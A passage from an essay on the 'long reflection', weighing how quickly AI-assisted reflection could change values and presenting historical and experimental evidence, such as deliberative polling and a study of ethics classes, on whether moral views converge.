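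The Japanese example is weaker than it looks, because the mathematician Seki Takakazu worked out determinants during that period, before Leibniz did in Europe. Competition also rewards useful beliefs whether or not they are moral, and for centuries it rewarded slave traders. Larks's argument is still a good reason to let science, trade and social experiments continue. He would also have people settle other galaxies while they reflect, but that would give up the main thing a delay was meant to protect.

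### Could reflection be quick?

These objections are much weaker if the halt is short, as MacAskill now thinks it could be. *For A Deep Reflection* likewise suggests that AI could help people make more progress in a few years than they would in 1,000 years without it.

Stocker considers an extreme version of this idea. By one estimate, all the human thinking in history amounts to about 10³⁶ computations, and a computer the size of a planet could perform 10⁴² per second, enough to repeat all of that thinking in a millionth of a second. But people would have to build the computer first, and they might make irreversible mistakes while building it. He also doubts that philosophy is mainly a matter of computation, because great philosophers drew on the conflicts of their own time.

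As Stefan Torges (2026) argues in *How long is the long reflection?*, AI can speed up learning but not the process of coming to value something new. A man set on revenge would still want it even if an AI system accurately told him that he would let it go after years of reflection. Different ways of reflecting might also lead him to different values, and the system cannot tell him which to trust. He could hand the decision to an AI, but he would have to choose whether it should follow his present values or those he might come to hold.

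This seriously limits how fast people can change, but it limits trade less, because trade can start from the values people have now. Quick reflection could settle many factual disputes and help people find bargains that nobody had noticed, but it could not ensure that anyone wanted a better future by the end.

### Objections to reflection as such

Some objections would apply even if reflection were quick. Wei Dai, for example, points out in a comment on MacAskill's viatopia essay that people disagree about which arguments are better. A society that wanted the better arguments to win would need some way to identify them. He thinks most people lack the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and that AI may make this worse or not improve it enough. In his view, the solution would have to include a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that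 convinced everyone.

Trade is a partial answer, because people can bargain without agreeing on whose arguments are better. But they would still have to agree on the rules for bargaining and what counts as a threat.

Wei Dai also thinks that morality is largely a contest for status. People adopt the views their group admires, and they rarely discuss this because admitting it would lower their standing. Secret ballots and anonymous debate could weaken the incentive but would not remove the habits of thought it has already formed.

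Stocker raises the possibility that there is no single best society. Citing the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he points out that Athens and Sparta each had real goods that one city could not combine. If so, people could reflect perfectly and still have to choose among several good societies. The search for one ideal would then fail, but a world of many communities or a division of resources between groups would still be possible.

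### Evidence from history and experiments

The best evidence that reflection makes people's values converge would come from groups that started with different values, had little influence on one another, and still reached the same conclusions. There are few clear historical cases. Many countries abolished slavery, for example, but often under pressure from Britain. Historians could look for societies that changed their moral views before outsiders pressed them to, and against their own economic interests.

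Experiments can at least test small changes. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), the political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues describe a long weekend in 2019 when more than 500 American voters discussed five national issues in small groups. The voters received balanced briefings and could question experts. The researchers compared them with a control group who answered the same questions without taking part. The participants moved closer together on policy and felt less hostile to the other party. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to return fell from about 80 per cent to about 40.

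Ordinary people changed their minds after a few days of organised discussion, which is evidence against the strongest version of Wei Dai's claim. But the organisers chose the format and the briefings, and people whose views converge may be moving towards the truth or only towards the middle.

A second experiment measured behaviour. For *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article and held a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. Campus restaurant receipts showed that the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52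 per cent in the charity group. Moral argument can therefore change what people do as well as what they think, although most of the meat group did not accept the conclusion.

Training and extra thought do not always make moral judgments more reliable. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order and wording of moral puzzles swayed professional philosophers as much as other academics. Making them pause and consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effect. A society that gave its best thinkers more time could still reach different answers depending on which question it considered first.
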